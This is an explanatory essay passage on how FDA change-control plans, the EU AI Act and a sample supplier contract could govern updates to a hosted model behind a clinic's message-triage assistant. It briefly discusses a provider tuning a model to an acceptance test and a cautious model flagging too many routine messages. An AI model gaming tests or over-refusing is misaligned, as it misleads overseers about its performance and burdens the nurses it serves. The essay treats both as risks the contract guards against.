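Regulators of medical products have already decided which updates a company may make without a new review. If a company sold the triage assistant to many clinics in the United States, the assistant might well be a medical device, because it affects how soon a nurse reads an urgent message. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would then review it before sale, and could require a new review for any change that might significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

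Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. FDA guidance for AI-enabled software, which the agency finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, which should be specific and possible to verify;
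- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way the manufacturer will release the update and inform users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

The FDA first reviews the plan and the original device. The manufacturer then tests each update against the criteria it set in advance and keeps the records. If an update fails, the manufacturer shouldn't release it. The ordinary rules apply to any change that falls outside the plan or departs from the protocol, and such a change may need a new application. A change to the plan itself may also need one.

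The law also protects against gradual decline from one product to the next by fixing the baseline for comparison. A company can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before those changes.

The plan doesn't bind the company that supplies the model. The FDA authorizes the manufacturer's device, and a hosted model inside it is a purchased component. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard under which manufacturers should, where applicable, get suppliers to agree in writing to notify them before making important changes. A provider that may revise its safety classifiers at any time under the same model name doesn't promise such notice.

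Hosted models also fit poorly with the rule that the FDA may authorize a plan only if the device would remain safe and effective without the planned changes. A manufacturer that controls its own software can leave it unchanged, but an assistant built on a hosted model stops working if the provider retires the model. The manufacturer could list "replace the model with its successor, if the successor passes these tests" as a planned change, but the FDA probably would not consider this specific enough, because a new general-purpose model can change almost any behavior.

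### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients and many AI medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, the company selling it, here the integrator, must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

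The same article exempts changes that the company determined in advance, if the system continues to learn after going on the market. The technical documentation must describe these changes and their effect on performance in detail, and explain how the system will keep meeting requirements such as those for risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The Act sets no statistical test or tolerance.

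The exemption's wording doesn't quite fit a hosted model, which usually stays fixed until the provider replaces it and doesn't learn while in use. The integrator would do better to rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment. In that assessment, it could describe how the model will be replaced and which tests a successor must pass. For most systems that are high-risk because of their use, including emergency triage, the integrator carries out the assessment itself. An unrealistic plan might therefore get no outside review, unless the assistant is also a medical device that needs an independent body's approval.

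The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses such as triage, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products like medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Nobody has much experience yet in deciding which model replacements count as substantial modifications.

Article 43(4) doesn't apply to a general-purpose model itself. Since August 2025, suppliers of these models have separately had to give integrators up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, but they don't have to keep an old version available or preserve its behavior. The most useful provision for integrators is probably Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information,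 technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements, and a promise about updates would fit well there.

### A sample promise

Such a promise for the triage assistant could read as follows, with numbers based on the clinic's daily traffic of about 400 routine messages and 21 emergencies.

| Clause | Terms |
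|---|---|
| Property | Within the limits below, the new version won't miss more emergencies, flag more routine messages, omit the "urgent" field, or change a dose in a draft. A refusal counts as a flag, because the clinic's code then pages a nurse. |
| Input population | English messages that patients sent to the clinic in the past six months, with the clinic's system prompt. The test uses 2,000 emergencies and 2,000 routine messages, drawn at random. |
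| Fixed baseline | The version in service when the contract began, and every version the clinic has accepted since. |
| Tolerance and confidence | The new version must pass every test at the 5% level. The share of emergencies caught may fall by at most one point, and never below 97%. The share of routine messages flagged may rise by at most two points. The test must find no missing fields and no changed doses. |
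| Model settings | Medium effort and structured outputs, on the clinic's own account with its usual filters, and again at low effort. Answers from a fallback model count. |
| Test data | The clinic holds the messages and the nurses' labels. It gives the provider a hash of the labeled sample before the test. The provider may not train on the messages. |
| Notice | Six months before retirement, with a list of known changes in behavior. If a version is dangerous to other people, the provider may act sooner, but must name the affected kind of request and publish how many harmless requests the change blocks. |
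| Overlap | Both versions stay available for at least 120 days, at unchanged prices. |
| Fallback | If the new version fails, the old one stays available until a candidate passes, for up to a year after the planned retirement. Requests to a retired name return an error. |
| Remedy | If a monthly retest finds a breach after the switch, the provider restores the old version within a day and refunds the clinic's fees since the switch. The clinic may also leave without penalty. |

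The limit on routine messages is meant to keep a cautious model from overwhelming the nurses. An increase of two percentage points would add eight pages a day, or about 40 minutes of a nurse's time. By the rule of three, meeting the requirement of no changed doses in 4,000 drafts rules out only rates above about 0.075%. At that rate the clinic would send out a changed dose roughly every three days, so it would still need its own program to check doses.

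The baseline clause is the hardest to carry out because the clinic needs retired versions to answer new messages. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore load an old version for a two-week test without returning it to general service. Newer serving software might change the old model's answers slightly, so the clinic should first check the reloaded version against its saved answers.

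The hash protects the provider because the clinic can't choose its test messages or alter the labels after seeing the results. Keeping the labels at the clinic makes it harder for the provider to tune the model to the test, because the provider will see the messages that pass through its service but not which ones the nurses consider emergencies.

A few of these terms exist already. OpenAI's published notice period would satisfy the notice clause if the company always kept to it, and Anthropic returns errors for retired model names. A provider offering a broader promise could take some of the properties from its published behavior guidelines.

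### Why a provider might refuse

The most obvious objection is cost. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. If even a few integrators reject each new version, the provider has to keep many old ones running. It could charge for this, and OpenAI already tells developers that some may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. But a small clinic's 421 messages a day wouldn't come close to filling the machines that serve a large model, so the clinic would probably get an extension only if many other customers wanted the same version.

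Liability is a stronger objection. If a patient died after the assistant missed an emergency, the family's lawyers could cite the written limit on missed emergencies. The provider can reduce this risk by stating in the contract that the limit describes a test on a given population, not any single message, and by capping damages. Online service companies already promise uptime figures on similar terms. But a missed heart attack is much worse than an hour of downtime, and a cap in the contract with the clinic might not stop a patient from suing the provider. A provider could reasonably offer the promise only to integrators that have their own safeguards.

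Providers might also tune a model to the test. This would matter most with a published benchmark, where a model can learn the questions without getting better at the task. If the test uses fresh samples with private labels, providers have little to tune to except the task. An integrator that preferred a cheap old version could also cheat by writing a test that no successor would pass. The one-year limit on the fallback prevents this from continuing indefinitely, and the provider could insist on agreeing to the test before signing.

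Tianpan.co's article raises a more basic objection: vendors can't credibly promise bounded changes because a model has too many behaviors to check. That is true of a promise covering everything a model does, but the sample promise covers only four rates for one clinic, and the clinic can measure them.

Providers have little commercial reason to accept even this. New versions attract customers, retiring old ones frees capacity, and Anthropic was able to cut its notice period from six months to 60 days. But providers sign special terms when the law makes customers ask for them. US health privacy law requires hospitals and clinics to have an agreement with a vendor before it handles patient data for them, and in October 2026 OpenAI let eligible organizations accept its standard version in their account settings. No law yet requires a similar agreement about model updates, but the EU's written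 agreements and the FDA's quality rules give makers of medical software a reason to ask for one.
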